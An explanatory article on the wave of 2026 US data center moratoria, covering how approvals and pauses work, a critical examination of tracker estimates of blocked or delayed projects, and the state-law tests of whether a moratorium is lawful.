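# How developers and law firms responded to the 2026 data center moratoria

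## What a data center moratorium is, and the pauses of early 2026

A data center is a building or campus that houses networked computers and the cooling systems, electrical equipment and backup generators that keep them running. Data centers supply the computing behind websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence. Developers build the largest ones, called hyperscale data centers, for a major cloud or AI company. These usually draw tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more, and one megawatt is enough for several hundred American homes.

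In the United States, cities, counties and townships make most of the decisions about where data centers may go. A moratorium is a government's temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a land use. In early 2026, dozens of these local governments imposed one on new data centers while they worked out what rules they wanted. By the fall, several hundred communities had adopted moratoria or banned data centers, and New York had imposed a statewide pause.

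### How a data center gets approved

Zoning divides a community's land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. The power to zone comes from the states' general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. States gave part of that authority to local governments through enabling statutes, most of which follow a federal model from the 1920s, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratoria on data centers and energy projects.

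Where local zoning already allows data centers, a project is a by-right use, meaning officials must approve it if the plans comply with the rules. Sterling Heights, a suburb of Detroit, began 2026 with such zoning, which dated from 1978. In WWJ's *Sterling Heights City Council approves moratorium on data centers*, councilman Michael Radtke complained that it let anyone build a data center in an industrial district by right.

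Other codes allow a data center only as a conditional use, also known as a special exception. A board then holds a hearing and may refuse the project or attach conditions. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, moved data centers from its by-right list to this category, according to Bommarito, after concluding that it had no lawful way to impose a moratorium. If the zoning does not allow data centers on the site at all, the developer needs a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on the land. Elected officials vote on rezonings and can vote no because their constituents dislike the proposal, so opponents have more leverage at this step than at any later one.

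The names and the order of the steps vary by state, but a large project usually needs most of these:

| Step | What it settles | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Whether the land may hold a data center at all | City council, county board or township board, on a planning commission's advice |
| Conditional use or special exception | Whether a data center suits this site, and on what conditions | Planning commission, zoning board or elected body, after a hearing |
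| Site plan review | Layout, setbacks, screening, drainage, traffic | Planning commission or planning staff |
| Building permit | Whether the structure meets construction codes | Local building department |
| Utility connection | When, and on what terms, the site gets power and water | Electric utility, under state regulators' rules; local water and sewer provider |
| Environmental permits | Generator emissions, wastewater, stormwater, wetlands | Mostly state environmental agencies |

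These steps overlap, and a moratorium catches different projects at different points in the process. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes a case in Trenton, Ohio, where the city amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. That December, the developer Prologis received a zoning certificate, a formal finding that the city authorized the use. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval in April 2026 and lost in June. Prologis says the city kept issuing permits during the appeal. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center 5-0 on November 12, but the developers cannot get building permits until they meet outstanding requirements, including state approval of their sewer and stormwater plans.

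### What a moratorium stops

DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted an unusually broad moratorium in 2025. For 100 days, the county would not accept, grant or deny data center applications, including those for rezonings, special land use permits, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, a guide for municipal governments, notes that the county let existing data centers keep operating.

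Most places that have explained their pauses define them more narrowly. Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped taking new applications for 150 days from June 8, 2026, but projects approved before that date may go ahead, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Mattoon, Illinois, set a size threshold of 21,780 square feet, about half an acre, and applied its pause up to a mile and a half outside the city limits, where it also has zoning authority. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold is small compared with a hyperscale campus. Developers therefore have to find out which approvals a moratorium freezes, what size of project it covers, and what happens to applications already on file.

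A moratorium can be confused with a denial, a permanent ordinance, or a ban. A denial ends one application and leaves the rules unchanged, as when city councils in Arizona turned down major AI data center proposals. A permanent ordinance sets standing conditions, such as noise limits or a required hearing, and a project that meets them can proceed. A ban prohibits data centers indefinitely. In Monterey Park, California, the city council adopted a 45-day moratorium, and within months voters banned data centers outright. Amy Wong, a resident organizer, told Governing that the vote meant future city councils could not overturn the ban. News reports often call a one-year pause a "ban", which makes the counts discussed below harder to interpret.

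Officials across the country give similar reasons for the moratoria. In DeKalb County, officials concerned about a proposed campus of about 95 acres cited diesel generator emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates. Officials elsewhere also cite the amount of land data centers use and the strain on the local grid. A more technical complaint is that the zoning code predates the industry. A code that doesn't mention data centers may treat a 200-megawatt campus like a warehouse or an office, with no standard for generator noise or water use, and a planning department cannot write one in the weeks it has to process an application.

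According to Columbia Law School, the law nearly always requires a local government to find that it needs the pause to study a land use or finish updating its rules, and to give the pause a definite end. Bommarito advises officials to assign the study tasks to named staff, with dates, and to start drafting the replacement rules by the midpoint. Denver has published something close to such a plan. Its pause runs to May 21, 2027, and Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) describes a working group of utilities, labor, industry, advocacy groups and residents that will make recommendations by that month. But the city council will take up the package in the summer, so on that timetable the pause will expire before the new rules exist unless the council extends it.

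Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, some of them covering solar, wind or battery projects, and found that 59% did not define the use they were pausing. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* warns that a pause may quiet a community temporarily, but the upheaval is likely to persist unless officials gather data, open up the process and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

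### The first pauses of 2026

At a special meeting on January 28, 2026, the New Orleans City Council approved two motions on data centers in a 6-0 vote (WWNO, 2026). It had called the meeting shortly after news broke of a proposed data center near homes in New Orleans East. Under one motion, the planning commission must define data centers in the zoning code and consider where to allow them and under what standards. The other imposed a one-year halt through an interim zoning district, a temporary classification under which the city issues no occupational licenses or other approvals for data centers. The year runs from the motion's adoption, and the council may extend it. The council's announcement treated the halt as already in force while the commission held its hearings (New Orleans City Council, 2026).

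Council members told WWNO that the ban would probably become permanent. Council president JP Morrell explained in WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year after concerns* that the city could not permanently ban something its zoning code did not define. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, a local advocacy group, called the pause a small victory but not a solution in itself (DSCEJ, 2026). It asked for a milder measure than a permanent ban, zoning that would keep data centers away from homes.

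Sterling Heights followed on February 3 with a one-year moratorium. Winkelman (2026) described it as a proactive step in *Sterling Heights puts pause on data centers*. City planner Jake Parcell told the council that Sterling Heights was a poor candidate for a hyperscale project because it had no site of 200 acres or more. But he had watched proposals move closer to the city, in Southfield and Washington Township, and had seen the crowds at public hearings. WXYZ reported that the city planned to completely rewrite its zoning over the year.

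Eagan, Minnesota, adopted Ordinance No. 643 on February 17, pausing data center development on all property in the city for one year, the longest period that Minnesota's statute allows. The council wrote that it wanted time to ensure "the productive and healthy development of data centers", which gives little sign that it was looking for a way to reject them. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted its own yearlong pause to reassess its zoning and infrastructure capacity. A developer that already held a county zoning permit has since sued.

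Many of the moratoria lasted a year, but some were much shorter or longer. Harvey County, Kansas, voted on January 13 for a moratorium that lasts through the end of 2028. Ypsilanti, Michigan, passed a 60-day emergency measure on March 3. Michigan had the densest cluster, with 34 communities by April in Bommarito's count. Some places declined to act, including Hood County, Texas, where commissioners twice refused to impose a pause after hearing doubts about their authority. Morton (2026), in *Siting and Land Use*, a newsletter article for the law firm Perkins Coie, called the local moratoria of these months "time-outs" rather than outright bans. That description fits Eagan and Sterling Heights well enough, but it fits New Orleans poorly.

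### The spread to December 2026

Nobody keeps an official count, and private counts differ by a factor of nearly ten. Deseret News (2026) cited a tracking site that listed eight active state and local efforts to enact moratoria or bans in May 2025 and 78 a year later. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, identified 54 local moratoria in a July 29, 2026 report, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In August, the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, a figure that Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) described as probably low. The news site Heatmap listed over 530 local laws that month, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, but its list included laws that restrict data centers without stopping them.

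KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), published on October 7, gives the most recent figure for pauses and bans together. Later that month, the research firm SemiAnalysis used a total of more than 300 moratoria. It is safe to say there were several hundred, but a more exact figure depends on what is counted. The number of pauses also does not measure their effect. SemiAnalysis reviewed each project and concluded that only three were likely to be late, accounting for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explained that the others avoided delay because the typical moratorium did not cover the project's site, permit or timeline.

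On June 4, New York's state legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Instead, on July 14 she issued Executive Order No. 62, which pauses discretionary state environmental permits for one year for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* says the choice may be a sign of hesitancy about whether the concerns were well founded. The order works through environmental permits rather than zoning, and its effect on a project depends partly on whether the state had already deemed the permit application complete.

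During the year, the state is to study how data centers generally affect energy, water and air, and to publish a framework for the payments and local improvements that towns might negotiate with developers. K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines II* (2026) described New York as the first state with such a moratorium. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Only three of the 27 approved measures were moratoria, all six-month pauses in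 Maine. Seventeen were full or partial bans, so most of these communities adopted a lasting rule without first pausing to study the issue.

The 40 results are lopsided, but they come from places where the issue was contentious enough to reach a ballot. Ohio alone held 21 of the contests, and nine of the 40 were advisory votes with no legal force. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a better guide to opinion beyond those towns, an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Councils continued to act after the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 on November 9 to extend its existing pause to June 30, 2027, one of several steps recorded in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Three more local measures, two in Clarksville, Arkansas,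 and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due for a vote in December.

### Who responded, and what they want

Developers find land, seek approvals and build the data centers. When a pause begins, they want to keep the approvals they already have and learn what the new rules will require. WilmerHale suggests that learning the rules may matter more, since they outlast the pause. The large cloud companies want computing capacity on schedule, and are often involved only indirectly in the local fight. The Trenton project, for example, is in Prologis's name, but reports have linked it to Amazon Web Services. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, represents the sector publicly. Its state policy director, Khara Boender, said the Monterey Park vote "sends a signal that the area is closed for business".

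Law firms responded by publishing many client alerts, which are short, free articles on new legal developments. The alerts also advertise the firms' services, mostly to developers and their investors. K&L Gates and WilmerHale both end theirs by offering to help companies with the risks they describe, so they have little reason to play those risks down. One estimate of the money at stake comes from outside the law firms. Bommarito credits Data Center Watch, which tracks blocked and delayed projects, with the estimate that these totaled $64 billion as of early 2025.

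Municipalities want time and control, though many also want tax revenue and construction work. In Colorado, Denver imposed a pause and Aurora rejected one. Residents are also divided. Lansing, Michigan, voted 7 to 1 in July to pass a 182-day moratorium, three months after the company Deep Green withdrew a plan for a downtown data center. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that some residents at the meeting worried developers would go to other cities, and that Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a pipe trades union, told the council a moratorium felt like "you're just unwilling to hear any new ideas".

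## Reading the estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects

The $64 billion figure often cited in articles on local opposition to data centers comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025. That period ended ten months before New Orleans and Sterling Heights adopted their pauses, so the 2026 moratoria cannot have caused any of the $64 billion. The estimate is still worth examining because later totals use similar methods and share its weaknesses, and because a developer deciding how to respond to a pause needs a realistic idea of what is at risk.

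### How Data Center Watch built the figure

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). On its website, Data Center Watch calls itself a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to large data center projects. Such a firm benefits when those risks look large, but Data Center Watch published the full list of projects behind the $64 billion, so anyone can check the sum. For its later totals, it gives away a summary and sells the project-level data.

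Data Center Watch searched local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements in 28 states where large cloud companies were planning or developing projects of more than 50 megawatts. It listed 16 projects, six blocked and ten delayed. A project counts as blocked if it has definitively stopped because local authorities denied a permit or the developer withdrew in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if something such as a lawsuit or an extended review has disrupted its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer proposes something similar nearby instead, Data Center Watch counts that as a separate project and still lists the original as blocked.

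"Delayed" covers very different situations. GI Partners' data center in Santa Clara, California, lost about five months while the developer appealed a permit denial, and then the city council approved it. Province Group's $3 billion campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, won approval in October 2024 on a 3-2 vote but stayed on the list, with a note that the substation and power lines it needs could cause more delays. The list also includes a blocked project in Cascade Locks, Oregon, that ended in July 2023, well before the stated research period.

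The dollar amounts are planned investment, not losses. A developer that withdraws a $14 billion proposal has not spent that amount and can build somewhere else. Three of the delayed projects had no disclosed investment, so they add nothing to the total. For Santa Clara, the firm used the property's $79 million purchase price as the project's value. It listed Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, as undisclosed, although it knew that the land had cost $39 million. Neither choice changes the total much, but they show that the valuations are rough.

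Data Center Watch warned in its report that blaming delays only on local opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". It named regulatory compliance, infrastructure, utility availability, economic incentives and market conditions as other influences, and said that each project needed its own assessment. But the summary at the top of the report omits this warning and attributes the whole $64 billion to "a growing wave of local, bipartisan opposition".

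### Four projects make up most of the total

The $64 billion estimate is the sum of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. The individual entries add up to $17.8 billion and $46.7 billion, so the total holds apart from rounding. Four projects make up about 89% of the total. One in Arizona, worth $14 billion, accounts for about 78% of the blocked sum. Three in Virginia, worth $24.7 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion, account for about 93% of the delayed sum. The other 12 projects come to less than $8 billion.

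The Arizona project's developer, Tract, needed land in Goodyear and Buckeye, west of Phoenix, to be rezoned. Residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources, and pressed officials to reject the project. Tract withdrew in May 2024. In August it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, after talking with the authorities and securing the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a nearby replacement as a new project, so it still counts the full $14 billion as blocked. Treating the replacement as a relocation would cut the blocked total to under $4 billion and the overall total to about $50 billion.

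QTS and Compass Datacenters planned the $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway in Prince William County. The county approved the rezonings, but opponents challenged them in at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, the plaintiffs appealed, and the litigation was still delaying the project in March 2025. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, lists Compass's subsequent withdrawal in the county among the setbacks to early-stage projects. Under Data Center Watch's definitions, Compass's share would now count as blocked.

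The $12 billion project was Culpeper Acquisitions' plan for 426 acres at Brandy Station, in Culpeper County, near a battlefield park. The planning commission voted unanimously against the rezoning in June 2024, and the county's elected board then postponed its decision at the developer's request. Data Center Watch described the project as inactive in March 2025, with no final decision from the board. The project therefore fits poorly in a category reserved for projects whose developers are still seeking approval.

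Amazon's $6 billion project in King George County had approval, a performance agreement and a tax abatement by December 2023. In early 2024 a newly elected board of supervisors voted to renegotiate the agreement. That April the board voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could have returned the land to agricultural use. The two sides were still in dispute in March 2025, and Data Center Watch's list gives no later status for King George or Culpeper.

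None of the 16 entries lists a moratorium as the reason a project stopped or slowed. Developers withdrew before a vote, neighbors sued, commissions recommended denial, and newly elected officials reopened old approvals. The closest case is Peculiar, Missouri, which imposed a lasting ban in October 2024 by removing data centers from its zoning ordinance, ending a $1.5 billion proposal by Diode Ventures.

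### How the figure became attached to the moratoria

In February 2026, as the first pauses spread, the data center vendor Introl presented the $64 billion as the value of projects currently held up, alongside news of the moratoria. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* put its account of the damage under the heading "$64 billion and counting". A reader could easily conclude that the pauses had produced the figure, or at least that it was up to date.

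Introl's breakdown also differs from Data Center Watch's. Introl reports blocked projects across at least 12 states and "dozens" of projects delayed by six months or more across at least 20. Data Center Watch lists blocked projects in five states and ten delayed projects in four, and it sets no six-month minimum. Introl's table also includes $98 billion disrupted in the second quarter of 2025, under a heading about the $64 billion through March 2025. The $98 billion cannot be part of that total, because it is larger and covers a later period.

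The $98 billion belongs to a series that Data Center Watch has continued since its first report:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
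| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The second row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*. For 2025 as a whole, its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives $152 billion in one paragraph and "at least $156 billion" in another, without explaining the difference. Fortune (2026) used the higher figure and reported the count of 48 projects, citing Miquel Vila, who runs the tracker. The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and TechSpot reported those for the spring. The averages are rough because some projects have no disclosed value, but they suggest that opposition has spread from a few giant campuses to many ordinary ones.

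Adding the five rows would give $516 billion, but that sum is meaningless because the periods overlap. The total for 2025 already includes the $98 billion from its second quarter, which leaves $58 billion for the other nine months. Events from January to March 2025 can appear both in the first report and in the total for that year. Separate quarters are safer to add, but a project delayed for six months could be counted in two quarters, and one delayed in the winter could be counted again if it is blocked in the spring. Data Center Watch does not explain in its free summaries how it handles such cases.

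People add the quarters anyway. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalked*, which condensed a Guardian commentary in October 2026, gave at least 120 projects for the first half of the year. That is the sum of the quarterly counts, 75 and 45, and the $200 billion is $130 billion plus $68 billion, rounded up. It also said the 120 projects were in 49 states. The figure of 49 probably comes from a different count, since TechSpot reported that Data Center Watch had found 843 opposition groups in 49 states. Uko's (2026) headline, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, left out "or delayed", although in the first report the delayed projects were worth more than twice as much as the blocked ones.

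Any estimate of the cost of the 2026 moratoria would have to start with that year's quarterly totals, but even those are too broad. Data Center Watch discusses moratoria as one part of a wider political fight, and its free summary does not separate the projects they affected from those that lost a rezoning vote or ended up in court. The trend is also hard to interpret, because the total fell by almost half in the second quarter, when moratoria were still spreading. That could mean that pauses have little effect on projects already under way, or that developers had stopped proposing projects in places likely to pause them. A count of disrupted proposals would not include the ones that were never made.

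### Relae's separate $64 billion, and Heatmap's count

A second, unrelated estimate of $64 billion appeared in November 2026. It comes from Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct, which keeps its own tracker of cancelled data centers. Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). By coincidence, Data Center Watch's first list also had 16 projects.

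Relae's estimate covers only three months and excludes projects that are only delayed, so it is best compared with the $18 billion in projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked, a total that accumulated over at least 11 months. The two trackers may value projects differently, but a gap that wide suggests that cancellations have increased.

McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Moratoria are not a separate category, which makes some sense because a moratorium only postpones a decision. If a developer dropped a project because it could not or would not wait out a moratorium, Relae's count would most likely include the project as a withdrawal.

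A rival count for the same quarter is twice as large. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put cancellations after sustained local opposition at about $130 billion from July to September, and at $260 billion or more for the year to September 30. Data Center Watch's figure for the first quarter was also about $130 billion, but it included delays. Heatmap drew on public records, regulatory filings and local media, and considers its figures an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It also left out some projects stalled by state action, such as the Texas governor's order to pause grid connections.

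A single giant proposal affects the number of cancelled projects less than the dollar total, and that number has risen steeply. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reproduces Heatmap's earlier tallies of projects cancelled over local opposition: two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in the same quarter, so most of those were probably delays.

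### Opposition, power shortages and record construction

Projects also run late for reasons other than local opposition. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due to open that year could face delays. Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described several causes, including limited power, shortages of grid equipment and rising community opposition.

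Sightline's full forecast was that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 might miss its schedule. In May, a Florida campaign site published *Communities are blocking $156 billion in data centers* (2026). Its headline described 30% to 50% of 2026 projects as "already delayed", directly after the claim about communities. The article itself correctly said that the capacity might be late, and listed power constraints first among the reasons. In July, Patrizio (2026) repeated the upper end of the forecast in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

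Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the estimate. Sightline had found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, out of roughly 12 gigawatts expected in 2026. Using satellite images and local filings, the SemiAnalysis team found more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, its forecast for capacity that the big cloud companies build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for space that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and the article is partly an advertisement for it. But the article makes a specific criticism of Sightline's method, that many projects announced for 2026 had no financing, no equipment on order and no study of their grid connection, so they were never going to open that year.

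The same criticism applies to totals of blocked investment. By April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly for data centers. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Most of those projects will never be built, even without local opposition. When a town rejects a speculative proposal, a tracker can record billions of dollars in blocked investment that no lender had agreed to provide.

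Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoria and found no existing data centers and only early-stage proposals. Maine, whose legislature came close to imposing a statewide pause, had less than 5 megawatts planned. SemiAnalysis's October review also suggests that the moratoria affected few projects, since it found only three likely to be late in areas that had them.

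Opposition can still seriously damage a well-funded project, usually alongside other problems. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned to generate its own power from natural gas. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on the air permits, ordered a public hearing and moved their target date from April to July 2026. The State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines in April and proposed fuel cells instead, but these need the same pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. Opponents slowed each step, but the missing pipeline is holding the project back, and no dollar total could fairly show how much of the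 delay each caused.

Meanwhile, Axios reported that data center additions hit a record in 2025, and the real estate firm CBRE found record construction again in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts, with only 1.4% vacant, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put all US projects at 241 gigawatts, more than double the year before, with a third in active development. CIO Dive quoted Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel as saying that developers had turned from new projects to existing ones in late 2025 because of "load queue constraints", meaning the wait for a grid connection.

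These records show that local opposition had not stopped the industry by mid-2026, but they are weaker evidence about what comes next. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, so most buildings that went up in 2026 had their sites and approvals before the moratoria began. If the pauses and bans reduce supply, the effect should show up around 2028 or later. CBRE's report already lists local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber connections. With so little space vacant, even a modest loss of future sites could matter to the cloud companies.

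### Questions to ask of any such figure

A lawyer or official who meets a new total for blocked, delayed or cancelled projects can test it with a few questions.

- Does it count only projects that have ended, or delays as well? If it mixes them, how much of the money is in each group?
- When did the events happen? A total published or quoted in 2026 may describe 2024.
- How much is left without the largest project? In Data Center Watch's first report, removing the PW Digital Gateway takes away more than a third of the money.
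- What happened afterwards? Fortune describes a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after a local vote against it. A count made between those two events could have listed all $16 billion as blocked.
- Where do the valuations come from, and what did the tracker do about projects that disclosed none?
- What is the total a share of? Heatmap sets its $260 billion beside the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026. But a project's planned investment is usually spread over several years and may come from a different developer, so dividing one number by the other exaggerates the loss. More useful is Heatmap's finding that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation.
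- Would the project have gone ahead without the opposition? That depends on whether it had land, financing, equipment and a grid connection, and trackers that rely on news reports and public filings often cannot tell.

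## Checking whether a moratorium is lawful

Developers facing a pause need to know whether it is valid, and lawyers writing for each side have published guides to the question. Vorys, a law firm that advises clients on data center siting and related lawsuits, argues in its April 2026 alert, *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, that many moratoria may be open to challenge. Columbia Law School's guide for municipalities explains how to adopt a pause that can withstand a legal challenge.

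The two guides describe nearly the same law. Both sensibly begin with the local government's authority under state law. If a court finds that the government had no power to adopt the pause, the court need not decide the constitutional questions, which are much harder for a developer to win.

### Does this body have the power?

Local governments get their powers from the state, under one of two broad rules. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly granted and those that necessarily go with them. Under home rule, it may act unless the state forbids it. Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply some form of Dillon's Rule, but many of them give home rule to cities but not to counties or townships. A lawyer therefore has to check both the state and the kind of local government that adopted the pause.

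A moratorium's lawfulness is easiest to check where a statute authorizes moratoria. Bommarito counts at least 13 states with such a statute, including California, Minnesota and North Carolina. Elsewhere, courts may infer the power from a local government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Columbia Law School supports that view by citing a New York attorney general's opinion and a 1979 Louisiana appeals court decision in a case against New Orleans.

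In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it. Hellam Township, in York County, had halted new residential subdivisions for a year from July 1995 while it revised its plan, then extended the halt by two months. Landowners filed plans in August 1996, about two weeks before the new rules took effect, and the zoning officer rejected them. Two lower courts sided with the township, but the Supreme Court ordered it to review the plans under the rules in force when the owners filed them. The township had warned that, without a pause, owners could always defeat new zoning by filing applications before it took effect. Justice Zappala, writing for the majority, replied that only the legislature could fix that. Pennsylvania does give municipalities a narrower power to set aside a defective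 zoning ordinance for up to 180 days while they write a correction.

Under *New Jersey Statutes Title 40. Municipalities and Counties 40 § 55D-90*, published by FindLaw, a town may not halt development to prepare a master plan or new regulations, which is the reason most towns elsewhere give for a pause. The only exception is for a "clear imminent danger" to residents' health, and a moratorium on that ground can last six months at most. Before a 1985 amendment, towns could adopt interim zoning for a year and sometimes extend it for another, according to the law firm Archer.

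Texas gives zoning power to its cities and very little to its counties. Counties typically cannot block development, according to a Texas Tribune (2026) article on Hood County. Hallas (2026), in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*, reported that the city of San Marcos had made data centers ineligible under its zoning and that a state senator had promised to contest the decision. Hill County adopted what appears to have been the first county moratorium in Texas. Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, reported in June that the county had replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers.

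The fullest official statement on Texas county power concerns solar farms. Franklin County asked whether its powers over roads and public health allowed it to pause them. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) concluded that a court would likely find such a pause invalid. The road laws cover only roads and traffic, and the health law lets a county enforce existing health rules but not write new ones. The opinion did not consider any other county powers. In the Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023), Gary Smith, a lawyer for residents who were suing solar companies, said that such opinions have "no legal effect whatsoever" and that a properly drafted moratorium could still stand. He is right that the opinion does not bind a court, but a county would still need another statute to authorize the moratorium.

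Hood County's draft moratorium cited a subchapter of the Local Government Code as authority to protect the land draining into Lake Granbury, according to *Is the State Sovereign?* by Texas Policy Research, an advocacy group. Two state legislators who opposed the pause had cited an attorney general's opinion, but another legislator called that opinion "inapplicable" to Hood County, according to Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy*. The commissioners voted the pause down in February and asked the attorney general to settle the legal question, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026). They were still waiting for an answer on August 11, according to Love's *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026).

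Finally, a state can take away local governments' power to restrict data centers. A 2025 West Virginia law bars local governments from limiting "high impact" data center projects in any way, so a county moratorium there would fail against those projects however well the county drafted it.

The table shows how far the answer varies.

| Who wants to pause | Power to do so | Main condition | Longest term |
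|---|---|---|---|
| California city or county | Yes, by a four-fifths vote | A current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare | About two years, in stages |
| Minnesota city | Yes | A study authorized or under way, or a hearing held or scheduled on new rules | One year, with narrow extensions |
| North Carolina city or county | Yes | Four written statements | As long as the problem reasonably requires |
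| New Jersey municipality | Only in a health emergency | A health professional's written opinion | Six months |
| Pennsylvania municipality | No | None | None |
| Texas county | Doubtful | A statute that grants the power | Unsettled |

### Notice, hearings and form

Bommarito considers procedural defects the most common reason courts invalidate moratoria. The required steps vary enough by state that a council cannot safely copy another state's process.

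The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* bases the procedure for adopting a moratorium on its length. For a pause of 60 days or less, the governing board must hold a hearing and publish notice at least seven days before it, unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to health or safety. A longer pause, or an extension that brings the total past 60 days, needs the fuller notice and hearing that the state requires for a change in development rules. A developer who sues gets an expedited hearing, and the local government has the burden of showing that it followed the procedure.

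Under California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a council can adopt a moratorium as an urgency ordinance without the usual steps for a zoning change, including a prior hearing. The ordinance needs a four-fifths vote, so two opponents on a five-member council can block it. Any extension requires notice, a public hearing and another four-fifths vote. The Minnesota Legislature's *462.355 Adopt, Amend Comprehensive Plan; Interim Ordinance* requires a hearing before a city pauses livestock operations or housing, but not before a first pause on data centers.

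How a council adopts a moratorium can also determine whether it is lawful. Many zoning codes are ordinances, and courts in several states hold that only another ordinance can suspend one. In *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993), the South Carolina Court of Appeals struck down a halt on building permits because the council had adopted it by motion. Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2001, so the many Georgia counties that used resolutions are less vulnerable to this challenge than they would be in South Carolina. A council can make a related mistake by adopting a moratorium as a general health and safety measure, which takes fewer steps, when its effect is to regulate land use. A court may then void it because the planning commission never reviewed it.

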